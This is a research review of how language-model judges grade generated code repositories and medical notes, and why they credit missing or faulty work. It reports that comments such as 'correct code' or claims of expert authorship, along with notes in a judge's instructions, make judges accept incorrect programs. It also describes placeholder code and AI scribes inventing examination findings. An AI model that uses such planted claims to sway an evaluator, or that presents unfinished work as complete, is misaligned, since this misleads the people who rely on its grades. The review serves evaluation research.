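The following procedure combines the parts of P2C-Ex with additions that address its gaps. Experiments on graded repositories support only some of the steps.

1. **Generate the file count and the tree with a program.** Hong and colleagues tested this step. A program is also the better choice for other facts that it can establish with certainty. In *Can Large Language Models Resolve Real Java Merge Conflicts?* (2026), five of the merged files failed an automatic check of their structure, and a language-model judge accepted four of them. If a repository has no files, a program can give it the lowest score without consulting a judge. *OmniStepBench* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents, uses fixed rules to find suspicious scores, such as credit for an empty output, and sends them to a second judge.

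2. **Tell the judge that a description is not an implementation.** Hong and colleagues tested this only in combination with the metadata. *K-Dense BYOK* (2026), which describes an AI research assistant, pairs the same two ideas in its evaluation. The judge gets a list of the files and must not assume that an analysis took place because a report describes it.

3. **Label each file by path and type, and list empty functions.** This is an inference. For Python, a short program can find functions that contain nothing but `pass`, which would give the judge the fact about data_loader.py that the tree lacks:

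```
README.md        documentation
model.py         source code      no empty functions
data_loader.py   source code      1 of 1 functions empty
```

The labels should contain only what the program has established. "Data loading: present" would be dangerous if the program had looked only at the file's name. In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) asked language models to check C and C++ functions for security flaws and gave them notes from a code-analysis program. True notes raised accuracy by just 0.02, while notes that falsely reported a safety check reduced the detection of real flaws by up to 19 percentage points.

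4. **Put documentation and source code under separate headings.** This is also an inference, since no one has compared the two layouts in repository grading. There is related evidence from security work. Liu and Gao cite a study called ALIBI in which separating code from comments that might be false protected vulnerability detectors better than telling them to distrust the comments.

5. **Require a path and line numbers for every feature that the judge credits, and check them with a program.** This is an inference for grading, though Arafat (2025), in *Citation-Grounded Code Comprehension*, tested a similar rule for answering questions about code. A program checked that every cited range of lines overlapped with code that the model had been shown. Across 180 questions about 30 Python repositories, it caught every attempt to cite a nonexistent file or an impossible line number. In the invented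 example, such a check would reject train.py immediately. It would accept a citation of the two lines in data_loader.py, because those lines exist.

6. **Check separately whether the cited lines do what the judge says.** For repository grading, this too is an inference. When Liu and Gao had a model verify each of the program's notes in a separate call and then showed it the ones it had refuted, accuracy under false assurances rose by 12 percentage points. For a second model the gain was smaller and not statistically significant. Adding warnings to the main prompt did not work reliably.

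7. **Grade some control repositories first.** The three artificial submissions that Hong and colleagues used can also show whether a new prompt works with a new judge. A repository like the invented one would be a useful addition, because a judge that passes the three simpler tests might still give credit for an empty function.

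## PaperCompiler: the revised prompt applied to other repositories

Hong and colleagues tested P2C-Ex on the same repositories that had led them to write it. In September 2026, Liu and colleagues tested it independently when they introduced their own paper-to-code system, PaperCompiler. They graded PaperCompiler's output with the original reference-free prompt, P2C-Ex and the reference-based prompt. Most of their scores barely changed between the original prompt and P2C-Ex.

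### The same repositories, graded three ways

PaperCompiler lists a paper's requirements, links each one to the passage that supports it, and assigns each core requirement to one file. It then writes a specification for every file, including forbidden shortcuts, and generates the files in dependency order.

Liu and colleagues ran PaperCompiler and PaperCoder on all 90 papers in Paper2CodeBench. Both systems used OpenAI's o3-mini to write the code, and o3-mini-high graded it. Hong and colleagues had used the same benchmark and judge, so a change of judge cannot explain why the results differ. However, they used Qwen3 and DeepSeek to write the code.

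The study was not meant to test P2C-Ex, and it included no empty or documentation-only repositories and no human ratings. Liu and colleagues also don't explain how they counted files or built the directory tree, so their version of the prompt may differ in detail from the one Hong and colleagues used.

The table gives their averages over the 90 papers, with the score gaps added.

| System | Original | P2C-Ex | Reference-based | Gap, original | Gap, P2C-Ex |
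|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaperCoder | 4.562 | 4.535 | 3.647 | 0.915 | 0.888 |
| PaperCompiler | 4.777 | 4.728 | 4.152 | 0.625 | 0.576 |

P2C-Ex closed 3% of PaperCoder's gap and 8% of PaperCompiler's. The effect is probably real, because the average fell for both systems at each of the three conferences, and all six would fall by chance only one time in 64. But the largest drop was 0.079 points. In the earlier study, P2C-Ex lowered PaperCoder's average by 1.39 points with Qwen3 and 2.29 with DeepSeek, although the DeepSeek figure may be a copying error.

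The new prompt didn't separate the two systems any better either. PaperCompiler led PaperCoder by 0.215 points under the original prompt, 0.193 under P2C-Ex and 0.505 when the judge had the authors' code.

ChatDev, a general system in which several AI agents develop software together, would have been a more demanding test. It averaged 4.043 without a reference and 2.877 with one, a gap of 1.166. But Liu and colleagues took those scores from the Paper2Code paper and report no P2C-Ex score for ChatDev.

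### Ten papers and four systems

Liu and colleagues tested two more systems on ten randomly chosen papers. AutoP2C reads a paper's figures as well as its text, and AutoReproduce also uses the earlier work that a paper builds on.

| System | Original | P2C-Ex | Reference-based | Gap, original | Gap, P2C-Ex |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoP2C | 2.700 | 2.700 | 2.088 | 0.612 | 0.612 |
| AutoReproduce | 3.375 | 3.013 | 2.650 | 0.725 | 0.363 |
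| PaperCoder | 4.450 | 4.513 | 3.825 | 0.625 | 0.688 |
| PaperCompiler | 4.813 | 4.850 | 4.263 | 0.550 | 0.587 |

AutoReproduce's gap halved, AutoP2C's did not change, and PaperCoder's and PaperCompiler's widened slightly, though by too little to mean much. If the judge scored each repository eight times, as it did in a later experiment in the same paper, each average comes from 80 whole-number scores. PaperCoder's rise then amounts to five points in total across those 80 scores and PaperCompiler's to three, while AutoReproduce's fall amounts to 29.

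Liu and colleagues describe three AutoReproduce repositories that each put the whole implementation in a single file. These repositories help test whether the judge marks a repository down just for having few files, which the first tests of P2C-Ex left open. For iTransformer, a forecasting method, P2C-Ex lowered the score from 5.000 to 4.125. The drop was probably deserved, since the file contained the paper's main idea but simplified the data pipeline and the experiments, and the reference-based score was only 3.125. The second repository's score fell by 0.25 points, and the third's stayed at 4.000. A judge that penalised all small repositories should have marked down all three, but three examples picked for discussion cannot rule out a weaker bias.

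All three prompts rank the four systems in the same order. With both reference-free prompts, the systems' average scores have a correlation above 0.99 with the reference-based averages, but they differ from those averages by a mean of 0.63 points with the original prompt and 0.56 with P2C-Ex. The original prompt was therefore already good enough to rank systems this far apart, but neither reference-free prompt gave scores at the right level, if the reference-based scores are the standard.

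### Four versions of one system

The ranking broke down when the differences were smaller. Liu and colleagues ran an ablation, an experiment that removes one part of a system at a time, on nine papers. They removed three parts of PaperCompiler in turn:

- Reconciliation checks the requirements against the paper and records which simplifications would weaken the method.
- Context slicing selects the requirements and dependencies that are relevant to each file.
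- Contracting writes the specification for each file.

| Version | Original | P2C-Ex | Reference-based |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full PaperCompiler | 4.57 | 4.42 | 4.38 |
| Without reconciliation | 4.44 | 4.39 | 3.86 |
| Without context slicing | 4.72 | 4.74 | 4.11 |
| Without contracting | 4.65 | 4.54 | 3.92 |

The judge ranked the full system first of the four versions when the prompt included the authors' code, but third under both reference-free prompts. Removing context slicing raised the P2C-Ex score by 0.32 points but lowered the reference-based score by 0.26 (calculated before rounding). Removing reconciliation caused the largest drop in the reference-based score, 0.51 points, but lowered the P2C-Ex score by only 0.03. Across the four versions, the correlation with the reference-based scores is 0.26 for the original prompt and 0.02 for P2C-Ex.

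There are only four averages, and each version produced only one repository per paper, so another run might change the order. Liu and colleagues also had an interest in the outcome. They chose to rely on the reference-based scores after seeing that cut-down versions of their system scored higher than the full one under the other two protocols. Their reason, that reference-free grading can reward repositories that only look complete, is plausible, but the averages alone cannot establish it.

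### A placeholder that a file tree cannot reveal

Better evidence comes from what the repositories contained. One of the nine papers was VDC, a method that cleans image datasets by putting questions to a model that can read both images and text. The full PaperCompiler produced a working interface to such a model, InstructBLIP. Without contracting, it produced a class called `InstructBlipModel` whose forward path, the part that should compute an answer, was unimplemented. The rest of the program fell back on generic questions. In outline, a placeholder of this kind looks like this (the file name and the code are invented):

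```
inference.py     class InstructBlipModel:
                     def forward(self, image, question):
                         raise NotImplementedError
```

A directory tree would list `inference.py` whether or not the class worked. In this case the trees may even have been identical, because PaperCompiler decides which files a repository will have before the contracting step, and the ablation left that earlier step in place. The same is true of the context-slicing ablation. So in two of the three comparisons, the file count and the tree probably did little or nothing to help the judge tell the better repository from the worse one.

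Liu and colleagues report VDC's scores only under reference-based grading, where the full version scored 4.75 and the one with the placeholder 2.50, so it is unknown whether the instructions in P2C-Ex helped the judge catch the placeholder. Removing contracting raised the P2C-Ex average by 0.12 points. If the judge had taken the same 2.25 points off VDC under P2C-Ex, the other eight repositories would have had to gain an average of 0.42 points each. With a reference, those eight lost an average of 0.24. The judge therefore probably penalised the placeholder much less under P2C-Ex, though it may instead have graded the other eight repositories unusually generously.

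Without contracting, the reference-based average fell by 0.46 points, and VDC alone accounts for 0.25 of them. The ablation should be read with caution because more than half of contracting's measured benefit comes from this one repository. The reference-based judge's verdict on VDC should also be taken seriously, because a model that cannot answer is a real fault and not a difference of style.

Two other repositories were scored under all three protocols and show the same limit. *Universal Neural Functionals* describes a method that must list every valid partition of a set of indices and build one component from each. PaperCoder's code kept only one partition, so most of the components were missing, although the surrounding program looked connected. The code scored 3.500 under both reference-free prompts and 2.875 with the reference. The paper gives the full procedure, so a judge could have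 found the fault without the reference by following the algorithm closely.

The other is PaperCompiler's own repository for SEABO, a method for learning from recorded behaviour. The code stops with an error in one mode that the paper's method includes. One critique rated this a high-severity gap, but the repository still scored 4.625 under both reference-free prompts. Giving the judge the authors' code as a reference lowered the score only slightly, to 4.375.

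Automated checks can find some of these faults. The check for empty functions suggested earlier would catch the VDC placeholder if it also looked for functions that only raise `NotImplementedError`. It would miss the SEABO error, which affects only one branch of a longer function, and the single partition, which is ordinary working code. It would also miss the VDC failure without context slicing, in which the program returned the same answer to every question.

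### Why the two studies disagree

Seo and colleagues called reference-free grading a "reliable proxy" for reference-based grading because the two correlated, and Hong and colleagues also relied mainly on a correlation to show that P2C-Ex worked. Correlations do not measure inflation, so the better correlations in one study are compatible with the persistent gaps in the other.

That does not fully resolve the disagreement, because Hong and colleagues also found lower scores. Their average gap for generated code shrank from 1.07 points to 0.17. The remaining disagreement must come from differences in the repositories or in how the two teams applied the prompt.

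The most likely difference is that more of the earlier repositories were missing whole files, which the directory tree can reveal. PaperCoder averaged 3.647 in reference-based grading when o3-mini wrote the code, compared with 1.83 with Qwen3 and 2.25 with DeepSeek, so the o3-mini repositories were probably more complete. The effect of P2C-Ex on each system also differed between the two studies. In the first, it greatly lowered PaperCoder's scores and left those of AutoReproduce with DeepSeek unchanged. In the second, it lowered AutoReproduce's scores and barely changed PaperCoder's. This makes sense if the prompt's effect depends on what a particular repository lacks.

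The faults that Liu and colleagues recorded fit this explanation. They assigned one main label by hand to each of 5,210 critiques from the reference-based judge. Among the critiques of PaperCoder, 28.0% concerned a weakened or altered algorithm and only 12.3% a missing core component. For PaperCompiler the shares were 24.6% and 6.8%. Absent files account for even less, because a component can also be missing from a file that exists. Another label covered features that appear only in a configuration file, which P2C-Ex specifically warns about, but it was not among the five most frequent.

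In that analysis, 3.0% of the critiques of PaperCoder and 3.7% of those of PaperCompiler were labeled "external protocol hallucination." This label refers to a fault in the generated code, apparently the invention of a procedure that the paper had left to an outside benchmark or tool, and not to a hallucination by the evaluator. The labels record what each critique complained about but not whether the complaint was true, so the analysis can't show how often the judge made false statements, even though it covers a large set of critiques read by hand.

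Scores near the top of the scale are another problem. An average of 4.562 means that at least 56% of PaperCoder's scores were 5s. For PaperCompiler the minimum is 77%, and with P2C-Ex it is still 72%. When most repositories get the same score, it is hard to tell which is better, and a few 4s can reverse the order of two versions. This helps explain the confused ranking in the ablation, but not why P2C-Ex failed to lower the scores, which had plenty of room to fall.

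Some of the remaining gap may also come from details that appear only in the authors' code, which P2C-Ex cannot supply.

Nobody has tested these explanations, and there are few other results to compare. Papers on similar systems often use different measures. *ReproAgent* (2026), for example, reports scores of 73.7 for its own system and 45.1 for PaperCoder on PaperBench Code-Dev, a benchmark for code implementations, but we can't infer anything about P2C-Ex from those scores.

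A direct test would start with complete repositories and damage them in two ways. In one set of copies, the researchers would delete a growing number of files. In the other, they would keep the same files but replace their code with placeholders. If P2C-Ex works mainly by exposing missing files, it should lower the scores of the first set far more than the original prompt does, and make much less difference to the second.

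## Why a judge credits what is missing

Hong and colleagues gave the judge basic facts about the repository, on the view that it invents files because it lacks them. Experiments on other kinds of judging suggest three deeper causes:

- Absence is hard to detect, because a missing part leaves no text to examine.
- The judge expects the part, because the paper describes it and similar projects have it.
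- Judges are lenient when they have no reference.

The causes can act together. Most of the evidence comes from short documents, single files or questions with one right answer, so it only partly applies to repositories.

### A missing part leaves no text to examine

*AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models can spot deletions. It gave 14 models a document and a copy with about 10% of the lines removed, and asked which lines were missing. The documents were poems, sequences of numbers, and GitHub pull requests (proposed changes to a code project). A short program could solve the task perfectly by comparing the two versions.

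The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning, averaged an F1 score of 71.2%. On pull requests, no model scored above 40.0%. OpenAI's o3-mini, the model that graded the Paper2Code repositories, scored 65.0% on poems and 78.1% on numbers but only 38.9% on pull requests.

Three of the models also took the opposite test, in which they had to find lines that the researchers had inserted. All three scored at least 86.2% on pull requests. This comparison probably exaggerates how much harder it is to notice missing lines than inserted ones, because the inserted lines came from the Harry Potter books and would stand out in any code.

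Fu and colleagues suggest that the cause is attention, the mechanism these models use to relate pieces of text to each other. Attention can only pick out text that is present, so it has nothing to pick out where a line was deleted. To test this, they marked each gap with the words "missing line". The table shows the F1 scores on pull requests.

| Model | Gaps unmarked | Gaps marked |
|---|---|---|
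| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 35.7% | 64.9% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 31.3% | 46.8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 29.0% | 46.8% |

The improvement is large, but it doesn't prove the explanation. The markers also show the model how many lines are missing and where, which would help any reader.

A repository judge has a harder job than these models did, because it isn't shown the complete version. Its situation is closer to that of a model checking medical notes. Clinics increasingly use AI "scribes" that listen to a consultation and write the note, and a second model often checks the note against the transcript. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) measured how well such judges notice missing facts. The transcript corresponds to the research paper and the note to the repository.

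The researchers needed notes that certainly lacked a known fact. They couldn't use clinicians' notes as a standard because all 98 they checked from two public collections differed from their transcripts in an important way. So they had a model list the facts in each transcript, had three other models audit the list, and repaired the note to match. They then deleted one fact, and a panel of models checked that it was gone. The panel rejected 44% of the attempts to remove a fact completely, mostly because the note still contained the fact somewhere or no longer read naturally. The final test used 293 notes with an omission, 202 with an added or altered fact, and 112 intact notes.

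For each flawed note, Fox and colleagues checked whether the judge scored it below the intact version. Ties counted as half, so guessing would give 0.5. The eight simple judge designs they tried differed in whether the prompt mentioned completeness, whether the judge gave a verdict or a score, and whether it answered once or eight times. The designs scored 0.79 to 0.94 on added or altered facts but only 0.50 to 0.63 on omissions.

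In practice, a judge sees one note without an intact version to compare it with. Under those conditions, the best of the designs that gave scores flagged 8.3% of the notes with an omission and 6.5% of the intact ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Asking the judge to check completeness as well as accuracy raised the omission result by about 0.05 on average, and the judge also flagged more intact notes. P2C-Ex includes a similar general demand for completeness, which may be one reason it changed so little when Liu and colleagues tried it.

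### What helped the medical judges

Fox and colleagues next used a program called GEPA to improve the prompts. GEPA runs a prompt on examples, has a model read the mistakes and rewrite the prompt, and keeps rewrites that score better. The main experiment used 45 consultations to produce rewrites, another 20 to choose which to keep, and 47 more, held back until the end, for a final test.

GEPA produced no lasting improvement. Its best prompt for checking individual facts scored 5.2 percentage points higher than the original on the 20 consultations but 2.3 points lower on the 47. The gain on the 20 came from eight comparisons that improved and three that worsened, a difference well within chance. The best simple judge gained only 0.4 points on the final test.

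Limits on the judge's output also handicapped the search. An earlier run of GEPA had produced a prompt that told the judge to list the facts in the transcript and then look for each one in the note. This takes many tokens, but the researchers had turned off reasoning and capped each answer at 1,024 tokens. When they let the judge reason at length with the same prompt, its result on omissions rose from 0.546 to 0.669 on the held-out notes.

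They also built a pipeline that does the same thing in separate steps. One model lists the facts without seeing the note, another audits the list and grades each fact's importance, and the judge then decides whether each fact is present. The pipeline flags a note if any critical fact is absent. The table compares both methods with the best simple design on the full set of notes. For the pipeline, the first two columns use the share of facts it found in the note.

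| Method | Ranking, added or altered facts | Ranking, omissions | Notes with omissions flagged | Intact notes flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best simple design | 0.939 | 0.634 | 8.3% | 6.5% |
| Separate check of each fact | 0.661 | 0.795 | 24.6% | 2.7% |
| GEPA's prompt with reasoning | 0.978 | 0.670 | 36.9% | 6.2% |

Both methods beat the simple judge, but each still missed more than 60% of the omissions. The researchers also chose the rules for flagging notes after seeing some of the results, so the methods may look slightly better than they are. The pipeline works much as the researchers did when they built the test, which could have given it an advantage. However, a cruder method with its own prompts and list of facts ranked omissions about as well as a simpler version of the pipeline, so that similarity is less likely to explain the result.

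A further experiment separated the effect of having the list of facts from the effect of checking each fact individually. A simple judge scored 0.570 on omissions in the held-out notes. It scored 0.634 when the list was added to its prompt but it still gave one overall score. A judge that gave a separate verdict on every fact scored 0.786, so having the list accounted for about a third of the gain.

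This plausibly explains what goes wrong under the Paper2Code protocol. The prompt requires the judge to identify the paper's key aspects, so the judge may well list them, but it never has to record whether each one is in the code.

The comparison has limits. A missing fact is one of about 38 in a medical note, while a missing training script may be a third of a small repository and should be easier to notice. Code can also reveal what is missing, as when `main.py` imports a `trainer` module that does not exist. But repositories are much longer than medical notes, and a judge can mistake an empty function with a convincing name for a working one.

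One medical result closely fits the documentation-only repositories. When researchers deleted a fact from one part of a note but left it stated elsewhere, the best simple judge scored 0.526 on omissions, almost the same as guessing. When they removed the fact completely, it scored 0.690. A README that describes a missing trainer leaves a similar trace, although a medical fact stated elsewhere still informs the reader, whereas a description of a trainer can't replace the code.

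### The paper leads the judge to expect the part

Models' difficulty noticing what is missing does not explain very well why the empty repository averaged 3.89 out of 5. In *AbsenceBench*, models did better when a larger share of the document was missing, so an empty repository should be the easiest case. The judge had just read a whole paper describing the method, and it may have graded the code that the paper implied.

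A file count of zero brought the average down to 1.0, which fits both explanations. The line "File Count: 0" gives the judge text about the absence, much like the markers in *AbsenceBench*, and directly contradicts the expectation.

AI medical scribes can fill in what a note usually contains, even when it didn't happen. Fox and colleagues report that two of three commercial scribes wrote up physical examinations for telephone consultations. The scribes had turned what patients said into examination findings, in the part of the note where a doctor would normally record them. These systems wrote notes rather than judging them, so the example shows only that such errors occur.

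The closest evidence for judges of code comes from references to things that do not exist. In *DELULU*, Erfanian, Troncoso and colleagues (2026) took real code from GitHub and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 change one element to something plausible but false. The change could be an invented import (a line that loads a package), an invented method, an invalid parameter or an undefined variable. A judge saw the correct and altered versions separately and got credit only if it accepted the correct one and rejected the altered one. Random answers would earn credit 25% of the time.

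In an initial test on about 40,000 pairs, all four judges did worst on invented imports. GLM-4.7 got 17% of these pairs right, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 got 52%, and GPT-5.2-Codex got 56%. On undefined variables, they got between 42% and 90% right.

These figures probably understate the judges' ability. Nobody had yet run the code, and some of the supposedly invented packages may have been real. A judge that correctly accepted such a package would have lost credit.

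Erfanian and colleagues then ran both versions of each program. They kept a pair only if the correct version worked and the altered one failed with the expected error, and three human experts reviewed the remaining pairs. This left 1,951 pairs. They tested eight judges on these pairs, and the table shows four of the judges.

| Judge | All pairs | Invented imports | Undefined variables |
|---|---|---|---|
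| GPT-4o-mini | 52.3% | 48.7% | 58.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 82.8% | 67.9% | 94.6% |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 88.2% | 75.4% | 96.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 92.1% | 83.4% | 98.1% |

GPT-5.2-Codex is the only judge that was used in both tests. Its result on imports rose from 56% to 75.4%, even though the researchers had removed the easiest pairs before the second test. False labels were therefore probably a serious problem in the first test, but removing files that depended on other files may also have changed the difficulty.

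The contrast between imports and variables matters more here than the totals. A judge can find an undefined variable by reading the file, but to decide whether an imported package exists, it has to rely on memory or on whether the name sounds right. The results suggest that judges often accept a package because its name is plausible. But the judges may also simply not have known the packages, since the code used versions released as recently as September 2025.

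A missing `train.py` is more like the undefined variable, because the prompt contains the evidence that it is missing. Strong judges handled such cases well in single files that averaged about 150 lines. *DELULU* does not establish whether they can do so across a whole repository.

Judges that grade repositories may plausibly credit missing code because they expect it to be there, but this explanation is largely untested. Researchers could test it by removing two equally important components from complete repositories, one that nearly every project has, such as a training loop, and one specific to the paper. If the judge relies on what projects usually contain, it should overlook the absence of the common component more often.

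### Judges are lenient without a reference

Some judges approve too much. *LLM Judges Can Be Too Generous When There Is No Reference Answer* (Kranti and Vajjala, 2026) tested judges on answers in three languages, with and without a correct answer in the prompt. Without one, the judges tended to give credit for wrong answers. Adding it reversed up to 85% of their decisions in some settings, and a sample of human judgments generally agreed with the changes. This is the most direct evidence that the lack of a reference can itself inflate grades.

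Similar inflation appears on rating scales. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) had 12 judge models rate single responses to 5,000 prompts. Their ratings bunched near the top of the scale, as the Paper2Code scores did. According to the paper, this happens because most responses look good when a judge sees them in isolation.

*LLM-As-a-Judge Bias*, a study by the AICET research group at the National University of Singapore, describes how 14 models judged written feedback on 366 faulty Python programs by high-school students. The judges correctly identified more than 96% of the valid feedback but less than 25% of the invalid feedback. They assessed comments about code, not the code itself, so these figures do not measure how often judges approve faulty programs.

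The experiment also shows that the judges' errors mostly ran in the same direction. A majority vote should have removed many of the errors if they were random, but it reduced the largest error in the estimated share of valid feedback only from 17.6% to 14.8%. Rejecting any feedback that at least four of the 14 judges rejected reduced the largest error to 2.8%. The full paper, *Beyond Consensus* (2025), calls this pattern of errors agreeableness bias.

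The AICET results show leniency, but they do not show that a missing reference caused it. In *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) offer a more specific explanation, that judges grade badly when they could not have answered the question themselves. They collected 1,200 answers from six models to questions in finance, mathematics and reasoning, and had people mark each answer correct or incorrect. Five of the models then graded the answers with and without a human-written reference.

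The next table shows the agreement between judges and people, measured by Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no more than chance. The table separates questions the judge had answered correctly when it took the test itself from those it had not.

| Judge | Could answer, no reference | Could answer, reference | Could not answer, no reference | Could not answer, reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
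| GPT-4o | 0.46 | 0.59 | 0.16 | 0.81 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.61 | 0.73 | 0.13 | 0.69 |
| Phi 4 | 0.48 | 0.67 | 0.03 | 0.56 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.31 | 0.54 | 0.08 | 0.56 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.23 | 0.43 | 0.18 | 0.65 |

The judges did little better than chance on questions they could not answer, unless they had a reference. Letting a judge write its own reference did not solve the problem, and for GPT-4o it lowered agreement on these questions from 0.16 to 0.13. Across the five judges, agreement was 0.46 with no reference and 0.21 with a subtly wrong one.

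Poor agreement is not the same as leniency, however. *Competence, Not Accuracy* (2026) models a judge that has to solve the problem in order to grade it. Suppose that it finds the right answer with probability c, that its errors are spread evenly over the other options, and that it accepts only answers that match its own. With k possible answers, the chances of acceptance are:

P(accepts a correct answer) = c

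P(accepts a wrong answer) = (1 − c) / (k − 1)

With c = 0.7 and four options, the judge accepts 70% of correct answers and 10% of wrong ones. The share of wrong answers it accepts approaches zero as the number of possible answers grows, so a judge that worked this way would be too strict. To explain excessive credit, we need another assumption, such as that the judge accepts whatever looks reasonable when it has no answer of its own.

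Some judges are instead too strict. *Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering* (2026) tested judges on 4,530 answers to questions about perovskite solar cells. Claude Opus 5.5 rejected 30.7% of the correct answers when it had no reference, because it could not verify the statistics in them, compared with 2.3% when it had one.

The Paper2Code judge gave low scores to the poor repositories that PaperCoder produced with small open models, yet it gave an empty repository nearly 4. Leniency probably adds to the inflation in repository grading, but it cannot easily explain this difference.

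Adding the authors' code to the prompt would not isolate leniency, because the code also gives the judge a list of parts to look for, which could lower the score on its own.

A repository judge has the paper in its prompt, which gives it an advantage over a judge that must answer a question from memory. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) measured how much such material helps in question answering, using balanced accuracy, the average of a judge's accuracy on correct and on incorrect answers. The judge scored 0.645 when it had only the question and the answer to be graded, 0.852 when it also had the relevant knowledge, and 0.919 when it had the correct answer instead of that knowledge. A paper should likewise help a judge a good deal, as long as it contains the necessary details.

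A reference can do harm when it is only one of many acceptable outputs, according to the same work. In a test with summaries, the judge criticised correct sentences more often when it had a reference, though the increase was statistically significant under only one of two scoring methods. Coding tasks also often have many acceptable solutions, so the large benefit of references in question answering may not fully carry over to code.

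### Stronger models

More capable models judge more accurately when they are given the evidence. In *DELULU*, the share of pairs judged correctly rose from 52.3% for GPT-4o-mini to 92.1% for Claude Opus 4.5. A current model would therefore probably make fewer mistakes than o3-mini-high about what a file contains.

*AbsenceBench*, a 2025 test of whether models notice missing material, gave less encouraging results. GPT-4o averaged 42.0% across its three parts and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning averaged 69.6%, but on pull requests they scored 39.4% and 40.0%. Models have improved greatly since then, so these scores may be a poor guide to what the best ones can do now.

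In the more recent medical study, extra reasoning raised a simple judge's score on omissions from 0.570 to 0.670. A Gemini judge also did better than the main GPT judge. With one simple prompt, the Gemini judge flagged about 20% of the notes with omissions and at most 3.6% of the intact ones. Both Gemini designs in the study still ranked added and altered facts much more accurately than omissions.

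A model's general ability also doesn't reliably predict how critical it will be. AICET found that models with high ratings from head-to-head comparisons were not reliably better at rejecting invalid feedback. Gemini 2.5 Pro caught up to 53.5% of the invalid feedback, far more than the average judge, but recognised only 83.8% of the valid feedback, the lowest share of any model.

A stronger model cannot compensate for missing information. In *No Free Labels*, the small Qwen 2.5 7B agreed with people more closely when it had a reference than GPT-4o did without one. Claude Opus 5.5 is far stronger than either, but its kappa on the solar-cell questions still rose from 0.557 without a reference to 0.982 with one. This suggests that a better judge of a repository may stop inventing `train.py`, because the prompt shows that the file is missing, but will still have to guess at details that the paper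 leaves out.

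## Comments, READMEs and agents' reports taken as proof of working code

A file list can expose an invented file, but a judge may still count documentation as code. Three studies measured how much weight judges give to descriptions of code by keeping the code fixed and changing only the descriptions. Older and smaller judges changed many verdicts because of a short comment or note, but a coding agent's closing message barely affected three newer judges.

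### The same program with a different comment

Moon, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover*, tested six judges on programs people had submitted to AtCoder, a programming-contest site. They chose 200 problems in each of five languages, took one correct and one incorrect program for each problem, and deleted all the comments. Each judge received the task description and a program, without a reference implementation or tests. It had to explain its reasoning and then call the program correct or incorrect.

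They then made six changes that did not affect what the programs did. Three added a single comment at the top, either the words "correct code" or a statement that an expert or a beginner had written the program. A fourth added two or three comments that misdescribed the program. The fifth replaced the variable names with random strings of 24 letters, and the sixth inserted an unused function.

The table shows how often four of the judges accepted incorrect Python programs, calculated from the reported accuracies.

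| Judge | No comment | "correct code" | Expert author | Beginner author | False descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 36.9% | 49.0% | 39.2% | 29.0% | 17.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 36.5% | 48.2% | 39.8% | 32.2% | 23.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 19.3% | 34.7% | 18.7% | 13.2% | 14.5% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 16.5% | 41.9% | 16.5% | 15.1% | 7.0% |

The words "correct code" in a comment made all six judges accept more incorrect programs in all five languages. The judges also accepted more correct programs, so the comment mostly made them more lenient and barely changed their ability to tell correct code from incorrect. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy on correct and incorrect Python programs combined rose from about 72% to 74%, because it had been rejecting too many correct ones. But the share of all programs it passed rose from 42% to 59%, so a benchmark that reported this pass rate would show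 a large improvement even though the code was identical.

Comments crediting an expert had little effect on average, but they could still reverse a verdict. One task is to find the smallest number of power strips, each with A sockets, needed to turn a single socket into at least B sockets. A faulty program printed 0 for A = 4 and B = 3, although one strip is needed. The judge rejected the program for this fault when it had no comment, but accepted it with the comment "A recognized authority wrote this, guaranteeing the correctness of the approach." In accepting it, the judge wrote that the output "should be 1" in such cases but did not mention that the code prints 0.

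In that explanation, the judge described what the code should do instead of what it does, which is close to evaluator hallucination. When the program had "correct code" at the top, the judge noted that it outputs 0 where the answer should logically be 1, but accepted it anyway. This is better described as leniency, because the judge had found the fault.

False descriptions produced a clearer hallucination, though this one lowered the grade. A correct program for another task read the capacities of five means of transport and used the smallest. An added comment claimed that the program wrongly ignored ship departures. The judge then reported that the code ignored the ship's capacity, although the loop reads it along with the other four. It also rejected the program's formula, which ends in "− 1 + 5", and proposed an equivalent one that ends in "+ 4".

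The comments in that example misdescribe the program and also describe it as having errors, which may be why false descriptions made the judges so much stricter. Moon and colleagues did not test a comment that describes a missing feature as present, which would be the closest match to a misleading README.

Judges also became more lenient after changes to the code that made no claim about its quality. When the variables had random names, Gemini 2.0 Flash accepted 48.2% of the incorrect Python programs, the same share as with the comment "correct code". With eight unused functions added, it accepted 53.4%. It may be less critical of code that is long or hard to follow.

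Asking the judge to write tests first helped only a little. Moon and colleagues tried this with Gemini 2.0 Flash on the Python programs, having it write at least three test cases and reason through them without running anything. The words "correct code" now raised its acceptance of incorrect programs by 6.7 percentage points instead of 11.7, but they raised its acceptance of correct programs by almost as much as before. The judge's accuracy on correct programs with no added comment also fell, from 79.7% to 63.8%.

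### Notes in the judge's own instructions

The author of the code writes its comments, but the builder of the grading system can also add text about a submission, such as the name of the model that produced it. In *Bias in the Loop*, Zhao, Esmaeili and Fard (2026) tested such notes on pairs of answers from *CodeJudgeBench* (2025), a benchmark for judges of coding tasks. Each code-generation pair has one program that passed all its tests and one that failed, and the judge has to pick the better one.

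The notes appeared in the judge's instructions and always described the first answer differently from the second. One note called the first answer a refined revision and the second the original draft. The programs did not change. The table gives the share of code-generation pairs that each of two of the three judges got right. For the GPT model, Zhao and colleagues reported results only with the correct answer first.

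| Note about the first answer | Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, correct answer first | Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, correct answer second | GPT, correct answer first |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.0% | 44.3% | 80.0% |
| Follows an expert handbook | 78.1% | 23.9% | 84.2% |
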